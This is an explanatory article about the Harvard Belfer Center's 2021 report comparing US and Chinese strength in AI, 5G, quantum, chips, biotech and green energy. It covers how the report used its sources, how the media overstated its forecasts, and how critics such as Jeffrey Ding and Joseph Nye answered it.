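# "The Great Tech Rivalry: China vs the U.S.": The 2021 Harvard Belfer Center Report and Its Reception

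## The report, its authors and its purpose

The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, published "The Great Tech Rivalry: China vs the U.S.", a report of about forty pages, in December 2021. The report compares the United States and China in six technologies: artificial intelligence (AI), 5G mobile networks, quantum information science, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. The last chapter compares factors that affect all six, such as graduates, research spending and government policy. Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) argue that China already ranks first in some of these technologies and that in others, "on current trajectories", it will overtake the United States within a decade.

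The report's main judgement, that China will pass the United States by 2031, assumes that the trends of the past 20 years continue. The authors did not expect them to continue undisturbed. In *The Great Rivalry*, the Belfer Center web page that introduces the report's series, they reject the idea that the game is over and predict that the United States will mobilise a response in proportion to the challenge. This makes the judgement awkward to test, because if China doesn't pass the United States by 2031, the authors can answer that the trajectory changed, as they had hoped it would. A fair test has to look at the trends as well as at which country ended up ahead.

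### From transition memo to public report

The report began as a private briefing. After the November 2020 election, Allison directed a study of the rivalry as part of a package of transition memos, the papers that outsiders and officials write for an incoming administration. According to the Belfer Center, the people leading strategic reviews in both the Biden and the Trump administrations received the memos. The centre does not name the officials or the reviews, so the memos' influence inside government is hard to judge.

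"The Great Tech Rivalry" was released publicly on 7 December 2021. It cites the infrastructure bill that the House of Representatives passed on 5 November 2021 and a 25 November news story about Baidu's driverless taxis, so at least some of the text was only weeks old, and the public version must differ from the memo as delivered. It appeared in a series meant to cover five arenas of power: technological, military, economic, diplomatic and ideological. The series page offers four papers for download, none of them on ideology.

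Graham Allison, the lead author, is a professor of government, the Kennedy School's founding dean and a former assistant secretary of defense. He ran the Belfer Center until 2017 and still sits on its board, according to the centre's *Graham Allison* profile. His three co-authors, Kevin Klyman, Karina Barbesino and Hugo Yen, were current or former research assistants at the centre. Klyman had worked at the AI lab of the United Nations Secretary-General, and Yen had written the centre's factsheet on 5G. The team was small for a report covering six technologies, and it relied heavily on outside experts.

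Outside the field, Allison is best known for "Thucydides's Trap", his name for the danger of war when a rising power challenges a ruling one, as Athens challenged Sparta in ancient Greece. When his book on the subject appeared, the Harvard Gazette (2017) reported that he considered the problem the defining question of the 21st century. The report came out of a Belfer programme called the Avoiding Great Power War Project, and the series page describes China in the same terms, as the most formidable rising rival any ruling power has faced. The size of the gap between the two countries matters to this theory because a challenger that lags far behind doesn't threaten the ruling power. Allison had publicly taken a view of the rivalry well before his team compiled the report's figures, which is a reason to check them but hardly a reason to reject them.

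### "Near-peer" and "full-spectrum peer"

Allison writes on the series page that officials in Washington start by asking what to do. He wanted to establish first what had happened, on the principle that "diagnosis precedes prescription", and to give policymakers an "objective database" for rethinking their approach to China. Allison and his colleagues mostly keep to this and offer no list of recommendations, but they do give some advice. They say the United States must work with allies such as Japan on quantum technology, and that the field needs more money. They finish with a warning, borrowed from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that decline will be inevitable if Americans ignore the problem.

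The second purpose of the series is to change how China is labelled. In the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, given to Congress in April 2021, the office that coordinates the agencies, ODNI (2021), wrote that China "increasingly is a near-peer competitor" in several arenas, especially economic, military and technological. Allison wanted to replace that term with "full-spectrum peer competitor", which he argued China had now become.

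A near-peer comes close to the United States, a peer is level with it, and a "full-spectrum" peer is level with it across all fields. Evidence that China leads in one technology doesn't show where it stands in the others. The technology report calls the United States the undisputed leader in semiconductors and the uncontested leader in biotechnology, but says China has a commanding position in green energy. These might average out to parity, but they don't amount to parity across all fields. In its closing pages, the report calls China only a "serious peer competitor", without "full-spectrum".

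The phrase also started out narrower. Project Syndicate's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which Allison wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and published in August 2020, uses it only for "commercial and national security applications of AI". The 2021 report applies it to AI as a whole, and the series page applies it to China as a power. Each broader use needs more evidence than the one before, and repeating the label does not provide it. Williams (2025) still used the plainer version in *The Washington Quarterly*, judging China "a peer competitor in AI".

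### How the authors built their case

Allison and his co-authors collected no data of their own. For each technology they gathered published figures and the opinions of well-placed people, covering roughly the 20 years to 2021, and set the Chinese number beside the American one. Most of these figures are indicators, meaning countable stand-ins for technological strength: users, patents, citations, graduates, spending. Nobody can measure a country's strength in AI directly, so some stand-in is unavoidable. In the AI chapter Allison and colleagues use five kinds:

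- product market tests, or which products consumers choose
- financial market tests, or where investors put their money
- research publications
- patents
- results in international competitions

An accurate indicator can still be a poor proxy. "The Great Tech Rivalry" uses WeChat Pay's 900 million Chinese users as one of its product market tests, but that figure is better evidence of how people in China make payments than of the quality of Chinese AI research.

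The bigger difficulty is that the authors combine their indicators without a common scoring scheme or stated weights. Their verdicts also use different terms for each field: China is a "peer" in AI, has a "first-mover advantage" in 5G, presents a "clear challenge" in quantum technology and is "competing fiercely" in biotechnology. Readers can't tell from these phrases whether China is closer to the United States in quantum technology or in biotechnology. Nor can a reader who would give patents little weight and breakthrough papers a lot work out how much the verdict on AI would change. The overall judgement is an expert opinion accompanied by numbers rather than a measurement, though it can still be useful.

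The report's sources vary in quality. Some figures come from Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics on the field, or from the World Intellectual Property Organization. For the claim that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek has 700 million users, the report cites a January 2019 press release about the company's new products. Its 169 footnotes let readers check the sources. They also contain many of the qualifications, so readers who skip them will come away with a stronger thesis than the report fully defends. For instance, the main text ranks China first in the PISA tests of school pupils and the United States 25th, but only a footnote explains that the Chinese results come from top-performing provinces.

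### Eric Schmidt and the other reviewers

No outside expert matters more to the report than Schmidt. The AI chapter opens with his verdict that China is now a full-spectrum peer competitor, introduced with the words "states unambiguously". The footnote cites two sources, his 2020 paper with Allison and his August 2021 article *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*. The article calls China "a peer technological competitor", without "full-spectrum", so of the two sources only the paper contains the exact words. The report's own lead author, Allison, therefore helped to write a sentence that the report presents as an outside expert's judgement.

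Allison and Schmidt's collaboration predates the report. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an earlier version of the essay published in The National Interest, Allison wrote in the first person about working with an unnamed "prominent leader in the technology industry", evidently Schmidt. By 2020 the essay carried both names. Their stated purpose was "to sound an alarm" over China's progress and to explain why the United States "can and must win". They judged that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep a narrow lead in AI for five years, after which China would catch up and quickly pass it. They expected America to stay ahead for the decade in business software, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. They closed with five pointers towards a winning strategy, including recruiting talent from the whole world and cooperating with China where neither country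 could manage alone.

Much of the 2021 AI chapter is an updated version of this paper, so a good part of what the series calls an objective database came from an essay written to raise an alarm. The iFlytek figure is the same in both, as is the claim that China publishes six times as many patents in deep learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress. The tally of gold medals at the school computing olympiad has moved from 84 against 52 to 88 against 55. The chapter corrects at least one mistake in the Project Syndicate paper, which named the wrong Go champion as losing to AlphaGo in 2017. But it repeats the patent figure without Allison and Schmidt's 2020 caveat that the patent numbers needed "a grain of salt, since not all patents are equal".

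Schmidt is connected to the report in several other ways. He is the first of the "key sources" that Allison and colleagues list for the AI chapter, and one of six external reviewers of the whole report. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US commission that issued its final report in 2021, and the authors quote its view that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". He was also the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon advisory body that supplies the main verdict on 5G. The choice of technologies also owes something to him, since the authors begin their justification of the list with his Senate testimony, whose shortlist matches five of their six.

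The other five reviewers were:

- Don Rosenberg, former general counsel of Qualcomm, Apple and IBM
- John Holdren, a former White House science adviser who co-directs a programme at the Belfer Center
- Norman Augustine, former chief executive of the arms maker Lockheed Martin
- Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy
- Venky Narayanamurti, former dean of engineering at Harvard

The roles overlap here too. Qualcomm, which designs 5G chips, is a key source for the 5G chapter, and Augustine is the first-named source for the chapter on graduates, research and policy. "The Great Tech Rivalry" describes none of the six as a specialist on China.

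The authors disclosed all of this. They name the reviewers at the front and the key sources in the notes, and they take responsibility for any errors. Asking Schmidt about AI was sensible, since few people knew both the industry and Washington as well as he did. Nothing suggests that he or Qualcomm dictated a conclusion, and his reading the draft does not make a citation count from Stanford any less accurate.

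The report's sources overlap, which makes their agreement look broader than it is. A reader who meets Schmidt, the NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board on successive pages could easily take them for three separate sources, although Schmidt led both bodies. The AI chapter lists six key sources, but they include Schmidt and the commission he chaired, as well as Jason Matheny, a White House technology official, and the Georgetown think tank he founded. It would be more accurate to count four independent sources. A reviewer whose own verdict heads the chapter is also badly placed to tell the authors that the verdict is too strong. They needed a sceptic for that, and the list of reviewers doesn't obviously contain one.

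### Chips and export controls

The semiconductor chapter distinguishes leading-edge chips from mature ones. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The number is only loosely related to the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process. Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes, and mature chips come from older ones, which Allison and colleagues define as 28 nanometres and above. Mature chips go into smart televisions and navigation systems, and they made up 61% of all semiconductors produced worldwide in 2019. A country can therefore become the largest chipmaker by volume while staying a generation or two behind at the leading edge, which is roughly what the authors thought most likely for China by 2030.

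Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell listed technology to certain buyers or countries. Washington can use them to deliberately change the "current trajectories" the report refers to. In the two years before the report appeared, the Commerce Department added more than 300 Chinese companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. These included the telecoms company Huawei, which lost access to many advanced chips, and China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, which lost access to American equipment for making leading-edge chips. Allison and his co-authors accepted that these measures had slowed China down. But they advised against cutting China off completely from advanced semiconductors, which they thought would be "self-sabotaging" because China bought 36% of the chips that American companies sold.

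## The authors' case that China may overtake the United States

Allison and colleagues put AI first because they expected it to affect economies and security more than any other technology in the following decade. They wrote in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by AI they mostly meant speech recognition, facial recognition, mobile payments and programs that play games. They mention GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, only once, in the green energy chapter's list of breakthrough technologies, which also includes a new kind of car battery.

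### Artificial intelligence

The first of the five tests in "The Great Tech Rivalry" is what consumers choose. WeChat Pay, the payment service inside Tencent's messaging app, had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 44 million in the United States. The report counts this as an AI indicator because companies can use payment records to build other products, such as systems that assess credit risk. It puts Chinese firms ahead in speech recognition in every language, including English, and credits iFlytek with almost twice as many users as Apple's Siri. It calls facial recognition "no contest" because privacy concerns had led the United States to all but concede the field to companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. A footnote adds that America remained a strong contender in computer vision, the wider field that includes facial recognition.

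The financial figures were already moving in America's favour. According to the report, seven of the world's twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese in 2021, up from two six years earlier. But Allison and Schmidt had counted nine in their 2020 essay for Project Syndicate. The top ten AI start-ups were evenly split between the two countries in the essay, but seven were American and three Chinese in the report. The report doesn't mention either change. It also says that Chinese start-ups received five of every ten dollars of venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American ones four. The MIT Technology Review article it cites gives that split (48% to 38%) for 2017, so the figure was four years old when the report used it.

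*The Great Tech Rivalry* states that China overtook the United States in "overall AI citations" in 2020, with a 35% increase on the year before. Its source, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, shows only that China passed the United States in citations of journal papers, with 20.7% of the world total to 19.8%. In citations of conference papers, an important outlet for AI research, the United States had 40.1% and China 11.8%. For China to lead on the two combined, journal citations would have to outnumber conference citations by more than thirty to one. The 35% seems to be the worldwide growth in the number of AI journal papers rather than growth in China's citations.

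The report also forecasts that by 2025 China will have overtaken the United States in the most heavily cited 1% of AI papers. The forecast comes from *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis by Cady and Etzioni for the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. They fitted a line to the last five years of data on each country's share of highly cited papers and extended the lines until they crossed. They added the condition "if current trends continue", which the report's sentence omits. In a footnote, Allison and his co-authors do say that the United States was still far ahead in best-paper awards at major AI conferences, which they treat as a proxy for breakthroughs.

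The claim that China has six times as many deep learning patent publications as the United States has no footnote of its own. It matches a count by the research firm CB Insights, reported by Quartz in early 2018, of published applications that had not yet been granted. China later took the lead in granted patents too, with nearly four times the American number in 2023, according to *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI.

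"The Great Tech Rivalry" begins its discussion of competitions with the board game Go. In 2017 a program from DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, beat the champion Ke Jie. Eight months later Tencent's program also beat him, after giving him a two-move head start. Chinese teams regularly dominated the top five places in Stanford's reading-comprehension challenge, and Chinese pupils won many more gold medals than Americans at the school informatics olympiad. The Go result is good evidence that a Chinese company could quickly match a breakthrough, though DeepMind had made this one.

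"The Great Tech Rivalry" begins its longer-term argument with China's 1.4 billion people, who supply talent, customers and data. China was producing four times as many bachelor's graduates in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as the United States and was on course to produce twice as many STEM doctorates by 2025. Applying AI takes large amounts of good data, so the authors follow the investor Kai-Fu Lee in calling China the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity.

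But "The Great Tech Rivalry" also identifies two American advantages that it says Beijing could not copy. Half of the world's AI "superstars" worked for American companies, and those companies could recruit from all 7.9 billion people in the world. More than 80% of foreign students who took AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, and among Chinese students the rate was above 90%. This seems to conflict with the last chapter, which counts it as a Chinese strength that four in five Chinese students abroad now return home. Both figures could be right, since the first covers AI doctorates in the United States and the second covers Chinese students in all fields and countries, but the first is the better guide to AI. The inflow of AI researchers has since slowed sharply, although more were still entering the United States than leaving it when Fortune (2026) reported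 on the trend.

The AI chapter of "The Great Tech Rivalry" ends by giving China the advantage if the next decade is one of implementation, in which companies and governments put existing methods to work, and the United States the advantage if the most significant advances come from breakthroughs in algorithms and hardware. The case for China therefore rests on what economists call *diffusion*, the spread of a technology after its invention. Applying a known method takes data, engineers and customers, and China has plenty of all three. Making a breakthrough depends more on a small number of exceptional people, whom the United States can hire from anywhere.

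Most of this passage comes from the 2020 essay, which gave deep learning as its example of a breakthrough. The mention of hardware is new, and matters because America was much stronger in chips than China. The authors never say which scenario they think is more likely, or what to expect if the decade brings plenty of both. Their forecast for AI is therefore much less definite than the chapter's opening claim that China is already a full-spectrum peer.

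### The other five technologies

At the end of 2020, China had 700,000 5G base stations, which connect phones to the network, and the United States had 50,000. China also had 150 million 5G users to America's 6 million, and average speeds five times as high. *The Great Tech Rivalry* expected Chinese firms to lead in products built on 5G, as American firms had in the 4G era with the iPhone and Android, because Chinese firms would have users on fast networks first. It acknowledges American strengths in 5G chip design, cloud computing and the committees that set technical standards. Part of the gap in base stations is due to China's larger population. Per person, China had about three times as many as the United States, rather than fourteen times.

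Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter at the subatomic scale to send, process or measure information. The authors put China ahead in quantum communication, which promises links that nobody can secretly tap. China had launched the first quantum communication satellite in 2016 and announced a network of more than 2,800 miles in January 2021. The authors thought China was closing the gap in quantum computing. Google announced in 2019 that its machine had solved a problem no ordinary computer could solve in a reasonable time, and a Chinese university team announced the same a year later with a machine that was "10 billion times faster" for certain calculations. According to a footnote, experts had disputed both results, and the Chinese design could not become a conventional programmable computer even if scaled up. The authors also write that China was spending four times as much as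 the United States on quantum research. That ratio appears to compare an estimated $10 billion of Chinese funding, for which they give no period, with about $2.5 billion of American commitments.

American companies held 48% of the world semiconductor market and Chinese companies 5%, so the authors argue from trends in their case on chips. China's share of manufacturing capacity had risen from under 1% in 1990 to 15%, while America's had fallen from 37% to 12%. They write that SMIC's new 7-nanometre process meant its advanced manufacturing could "now rival Intel's", but say only in a footnote that SMIC had not yet commercialised the process.

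*The Great Tech Rivalry* judges it "more likely than not" that China will become a top-tier player in semiconductors by 2030. In the scenario described in a footnote, China leads in volume because of its mature chips, while Taiwan's TSMC stays ahead at the leading edge. South Korea's Samsung is close behind TSMC, and the United States and China trail by equal amounts. The United States remains the main supplier of chipmaking equipment and design software. Those supplies gave Washington a way to hold China back, but restricting trade could also hurt American companies. Qualcomm earned 60% of its 2020 revenue in China and Intel 25%, which helps explain the report's warning against cutting China off completely.

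In biotechnology, the United States had seven of the ten most valuable life-science companies, and "The Great Tech Rivalry" describes its lead as secure for the moment. The report's best evidence for China is CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses modified immune cells. In 2017 the Chinese company Nanjing Legend Biotech reported clinical remission in 94% of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the American company Johnson & Johnson agreed to license the treatment within months. By 2020 China sponsored more than half of the world's CAR-T trials. The authors conclude that China is on track to "dominate" the technology, but one very good result and a count of trials are limited evidence for such a strong claim. They also report that China had nearly caught up in papers on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, with 824 in 2018 against 898 from the United States, but note that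 researchers cite the American papers more widely.

The strongest evidence for Chinese leadership in "The Great Tech Rivalry" concerns green energy. China made 70% of the world's solar panels, up from less than 1% in 2000, while the American share had fallen from 30% to less than 1%. China also had 77% of the world's capacity for making battery cells, and 1.3 million electric vehicles were sold there in 2020, more than 40% of global sales. The report says the United States might need 20 to 30 years just to catch up in sourcing raw materials, though it also calls America the primary inventor of green energy technologies over the previous two decades. Americans did much of the inventing while China built the factories and the market, which looks like the scenario for AI in which implementation matters more than invention. The report doesn't draw this parallel, but it is probably the best reason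 in the report to take that scenario seriously.

### Research spending, graduates and patents

The final chapter covers conditions that affect every technology. In 2000 China spent $33 billion on research and development, 12% of the American total after adjusting for differences in prices. By 2020 it spent about $580 billion, or 90% of the American total, and the authors expected it to take the lead within a decade. This is the most convincing trend in the report, because it covers the full 20 years and doesn't depend on one company or one good year. However, the United States accounted for 60% of the world's spending on basic research and China for 20%, while China spent almost $70 billion a year more than the United States on experimental development, which turns findings into products.

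The graduate figures are less reliable. For 2000, "The Great Tech Rivalry" gives more than 500,000 American degrees in science and engineering and just under 360,000 Chinese ones. For 2021, it gives 300,000 American STEM graduates and 1.3 million Chinese. If these figures are comparable, the number of American graduates fell by two-fifths in two decades, which is hard to believe. The two pairs of figures more likely count different degrees. China's growth would still be large, but it can't be measured from these figures.

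In a footnote, "The Great Tech Rivalry" accepts that America probably has the better doctoral graduates, but says that quantity arguably matters more when the goal is a commercial product. That may be right for implementation, but it is much less obviously right for breakthroughs, where the report's own AI chapter gives the advantage to the country with the superstar researchers.

Footnotes considerably qualify some of the other comparisons. China's first place on the PISA school tests, for example, came from its top-performing provinces. According to the footnote, areas such as Beijing and Jiangsu scored about as well as Massachusetts and New York, which suggests that strong regions in the two countries were roughly level.

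The main text of "The Great Tech Rivalry" counts patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants seek protection in many countries at once. China filed 22% of them in 2019, up from 0.6% in 2000, while the American share fell from 42% to 22%. The authors mention only in a footnote that the United States led by a large margin in "triadic" patents, which inventors file in Europe, Japan and the United States together. That figure belonged in the main text, since the authors call triadic patents the gold standard.

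"The Great Tech Rivalry" also argues that government policy favoured China. Beijing protected its companies at home, subsidised national champions, gave them access to official data and acquired foreign technology by legal and illegal means, including theft. American companies faced stricter attitudes to privacy, a dysfunctional immigration system and the prospect of antitrust cases, and some were reluctant to work with the Pentagon. The paper lists top universities, more foreign partnerships, openness to skilled migrants and a tradition of protecting unconventional inventors as American advantages. It cites a forecast that China's technology sector might match Silicon Valley by 2025. It concedes in a footnote that Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies, which had already begun when the paper was written, could delay that date.

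### The comparison with Japan

In the 1980s, many people similarly expected Japan to overtake the United States as the leading economic and technological power by the 1990s, but it never did. Allison and his co-authors grant that China in 2021 resembled Japan in its slowing productivity growth, highly centralised development strategy and heavy state intervention.

"The Great Tech Rivalry" distinguishes China from Japan mainly by size. After adjusting for prices, China's economy was already 15% larger than America's, whereas Japan's economy and research spending never reached half the American level. In the 1980s, Japan graduated 80,000 STEM students a year, and its venture capitalists invested $900 million a year, a tenth of the American figure. China was graduating 1.3 million STEM students a year, and its venture investment in 2018 was $105 billion, 95% of the American figure.

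"The Great Tech Rivalry" adds that Japan suffered from "Galápagos syndrome", named after the islands where species evolved in isolation. Japanese companies designed clever products for customers at home and then struggled to sell them abroad. The report argues that China had tied its technology into the world economy, and cites Chinese 5G equipment as proof.

The argument from size is strong but limited. China had already passed the point at which Japan stalled, so it was not too small to overtake the United States. But large economies can stall too, and the similarities to Japan that the authors concede, above all slowing productivity growth, are reasons to think that China's might. The Galápagos argument is also stronger for 5G than for AI. Huawei had won 5G contracts in more than 40 countries, but the 900 million WeChat Pay users cited at the start of the authors' case on AI were all in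 China.

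## How the report was received and what critics of its thesis argue

Most people who wrote about "The Great Tech Rivalry" in its first weeks accepted it as a warning. Allison and Schmidt were among the first, with *China Will Soon Lead the US in Tech*, which the Wall Street Journal published the day after the report. They asked whether China could win the technology race and said the answer in "a new report" from Harvard's Belfer Center was yes. They didn't mention that one of them had led the report and the other had reviewed it.

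Allison and Schmidt's summary also made stronger claims than the report. In a passage that the blogger Schneiderman (2021) quoted the next day, they wrote that the report finds China to be a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and that China could soon lead in each of the six technologies. The report uses the phrase only for AI. On semiconductors, it says that America "retains its position of dominance" and that China may soon catch up in manufacturing and chip design, but not that China could soon lead. Allison and Schmidt also wrote that the NSCAI had warned that China was "poised to overtake" the United States in AI by 2030, but they omitted the commission's condition that current trends continue.

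They ended the Wall Street Journal article with a call for a national mobilisation like the one that produced the technologies of the Second World War. They praised a bill, passed by the Senate in June, to authorise $250 billion for science and technology over five years, and regretted that it had stalled in the House. Their newer figures for 5G base stations, 950,000 in China and 100,000 in America, were better for America than they acknowledged. China's lead was less than ten to one, down from fourteen to one in the report's figures for the end of 2020.

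A week after the report came out, Allison told the American radio programme Marketplace, in *China could soon surpass U.S. in crucial emerging technologies, report warns*, that the stakes were prosperity and security, and gave the example of an AI system that reacts faster than an enemy pilot. He thought it was debatable whether China's "wise choices" or America's "dumb choices" explained more of China's success. He also went further than the report in suggesting remedies: public investment in education, openness to people born abroad, and cooperation between government and business on 5G. He thought American companies had chosen entertainment over infrastructure in 5G.

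### How the conditions disappeared

The report's central forecast covers only the technologies in which China does not already lead, and it holds only "on current trajectories". The Week (2021), an Indian magazine, included both qualifications. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* quoted the sentence in full, but under a headline that China would overtake America in core technologies within a decade. The newspaper also wrote that Schmidt and Don Rosenberg, the former Qualcomm lawyer, had "endorsed" the report. Allison and colleagues thank both men as reviewers and add that no reviewer is responsible for the final product. Reviewing a draft does not count as endorsing it, though Schmidt certainly endorsed the report in his article.

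The Washington Examiner opinion column *China is winning the tech war* overstated the report's forecast the most. It quoted the report as arguing that Beijing "will overtake the U.S. in the next decade", but cut the words "in others, on current trajectories" from the front of the sentence. This turned a conditional forecast about some technologies into a flat prediction about all of them. The column opens by declaring that China is "already winning the wars of the future", though it also mentions American strengths such as 4G patents and an open society.

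In Kansas, *US now No. 2 in much new technology* (Schrock, 2021) used the report to argue for more science teaching in schools. News of the report reached South Korea through the Ministry of Science and ICT. Kim's Asia Business Daily article, *Harvard University in the US*, covered the ministry's notice in January 2022 under a headline saying that China "will beat" the United States within ten years. The article lists many of the report's figures accurately, so the headline probably left out the report's condition more because of how headlines are usually written than because of careless reading.

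None of this attention proves that the report changed policy. The Belfer Center's statement that two administrations' strategists received the memos shows only that the memos were delivered. The case for the NSCAI's influence is better documented. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the commission's report as a lasting influence on the Biden administration's policy and staffing. It links the October 2022 export controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, but doesn't mention the Belfer report. Since the Belfer report lists Matheny as a key source and quotes Chhabra, ideas may have passed from these officials to the report as easily as from the report to them.

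At a February 2023 hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, a witness cited Allison and Schmidt's 2020 Belfer essay, not the 2021 report, as an example of exaggeration.

### Jeffrey Ding on innovation and diffusion

Few critics answered the report directly. The best-known objections are to the 2020 essay, to Allison's earlier statements or to the general idea that China is about to overtake the United States, and they apply to the report only where it makes the same argument, as it often does. In January 2021, for example, Cowhey and Shirk (2021) criticised Allison by name in *The Danger of Exaggerating China's Technological Prowess* for calling China the Saudi Arabia of data. They considered the analogy outdated and a cause of bad policy, because it implies that having more data gives China a big advantage. Allison's team repeated the comparison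 in the report eleven months later without answering the objection.

The witness at the hearing was Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who has developed the most detailed alternative to Allison's view. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) distinguishes a country's *innovation capacity*, its ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from its *diffusion capacity*, its ability to spread and adopt innovations across its economy. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and are used in most industries. Ding expects AI to be one of them.

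A country can do well on patents and papers and still gain little from them, because a new idea raises national output only when thousands of firms buy the equipment, train their staff and change how they work. Factories had to reorganise before they got the full benefit of electricity. Countries can also gain from ideas developed elsewhere. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He warns that foreign observers overrated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they looked at its inventions and not at how slowly those inventions spread.

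To measure the gap for China, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization. He sorted its indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The quality of a country's top three universities, for example, counted as innovation, and links between businesses and universities counted as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings in each group, so a lower number is better.

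| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China was almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. The method is rough, because Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group and an average of rankings hides how far apart the countries are. The United States also does worse on diffusion than on innovation, so the table shows a problem that both countries share but that is larger in China.

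Ding also cites a United Nations agency's index of access to digital technology and its use, in which China came 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. *China's AI Implementation Gap* reports a similar gap in cloud computing, through which many firms get access to AI. More than 85% of American firms used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. However, these figures concern older technologies, and the digital index dates from 2017. They give a reason to expect AI to spread slowly in China, but they don't measure how fast it has spread.

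Ding told the commission that the 2020 essay overstates China's ability to spread AI because it relies on the sheer number of computer science graduates. The 2021 report makes much the same argument from STEM graduates. As a minimum standard of quality, Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. This is a strange test of the ability to spread AI, since a conference paper is evidence of frontier research, and a university could train thousands of competent engineers without publishing any.

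Ding presents Allison and Schmidt as judging countries by their inventions. This is only half fair, because both the essay and the report give China the advantage if the next decade is one of implementation, which is more or less what Ding means by diffusion. Both sides think diffusion matters, but they disagree about which country is good at it. Allison and his co-authors looked mainly at Chinese consumers, who had taken up mobile payments very quickly, while Ding looked at Chinese businesses, which had been slow to adopt industrial software, robots and smart sensors. He grants that mobile payments and high-speed rail spread fast in China, but treats them as exceptions. His evidence is more relevant here, because most of the economic gains he and Allison have in mind would have to come through businesses.

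### Replies to Ding

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, discussed the book that set out Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, was persuaded by Ding's history. He welcomed the prediction that America was better placed in AI as a correction to "the Graham Allisons and Eric Schmidts of the world", and cited Allison and Schmidt's 2020 essay. But he thought the theory was of little use for forecasting, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. If green technology spreads more widely than AI, a country might need different institutions to benefit from it. That possibility matters for the Belfer report because its evidence for Chinese leadership is strongest in green energy.

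Ding replied that researchers can make reasonable guesses. For example, they can collect the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many classes of technology those patents cover. If the vocabulary of machine learning turns up in patents for medicine, transport and farming, machine learning is probably general-purpose. This answers part of the objection, but not Drezner's other complaint, that the benefits may take decades to arrive, so a government following Ding's advice might not find out for a generation whether it had backed the right technology.

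David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, disagrees with Ding about why Japan failed to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it failed because computers spread less widely through its economy. Kang thinks Japan was mostly too small, and that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its economy. Kang did not mention the report, but he was defending its argument from size. Ding answered that Japan's economy reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65%.

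Allison and his co-authors find almost the opposite of what Ding does: Japan's economic output never reached half the American level, and China's had already passed it. The results seem to differ mainly because they adjusted for differences in prices and Ding did not. The adjustment makes sense for comparing how much each country can produce at home, but it is less suitable for judging what a country can afford to buy abroad, such as advanced chips.

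### Two of the report's indicators

This argument applies to the payment figures. WeChat Pay's 900 million users outnumbered Apple Pay's American users by about twenty to one, but China has more than four times as many people as the United States, so the ratio per person was closer to five to one. Apple Pay also had to compete with credit cards, which already worked and which two-thirds of Americans still relied on, according to the report. Paying by card doesn't show that Americans are behind in AI.

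A payment app needs little AI to move money. The report does not compare how well Chinese and American lenders' systems predict defaults, which would help test whether payment records give China an edge in AI. The number of payment-app users does show that Chinese companies could get a new digital service to most of the population within a few years. This is useful evidence about consumer adoption, and it belongs in the case for implementation rather than in a ranking of AI ability.

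The venture capital figure is actually for 2017, and the authors probably mistook the year their source was published for the year of the data. Even with the correct date, it would not be a strong indicator, because it covers only one year, and a few very large deals can change a year's shares considerably. It also reflects what investors expected rather than what companies could do. The report's more recent count of the most valuable AI start-ups favoured the United States, and the authors don't comment on the difference.

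### Alliances, immigration and decoupling

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at the same Harvard school as Allison, published his view of the rivalry in the month the report appeared. Nye (2021) does not mention the report or its authors, and he accepts that China is a credible challenger and might reach its goal of leading in AI by 2030. But he argues that the combined economies of the democracies will exceed China's well into this century, provided that they work together, and that this will affect the balance of power more than China's technological progress.

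He adds that America can draw on talent from the whole world, while China's ethnic nationalism prevents it from doing the same. If Americans shut out foreign scientists for fear of losing technology, they will give up one of their biggest advantages.

Allison and his co-authors also count immigration as an American strength in AI, but they give alliances much less space, and in the AI chapter mention them only in a footnote. This weakens the semiconductor chapter most. In the report's own scenario for 2030, Taiwanese and South Korean companies make more advanced chips than either the United States or China. Much would then depend on which side those companies are on, and a two-country comparison can't capture that. Nye's argument is less of a problem for the other chapters, because having allies doesn't put American firms ahead in batteries or solar panels.

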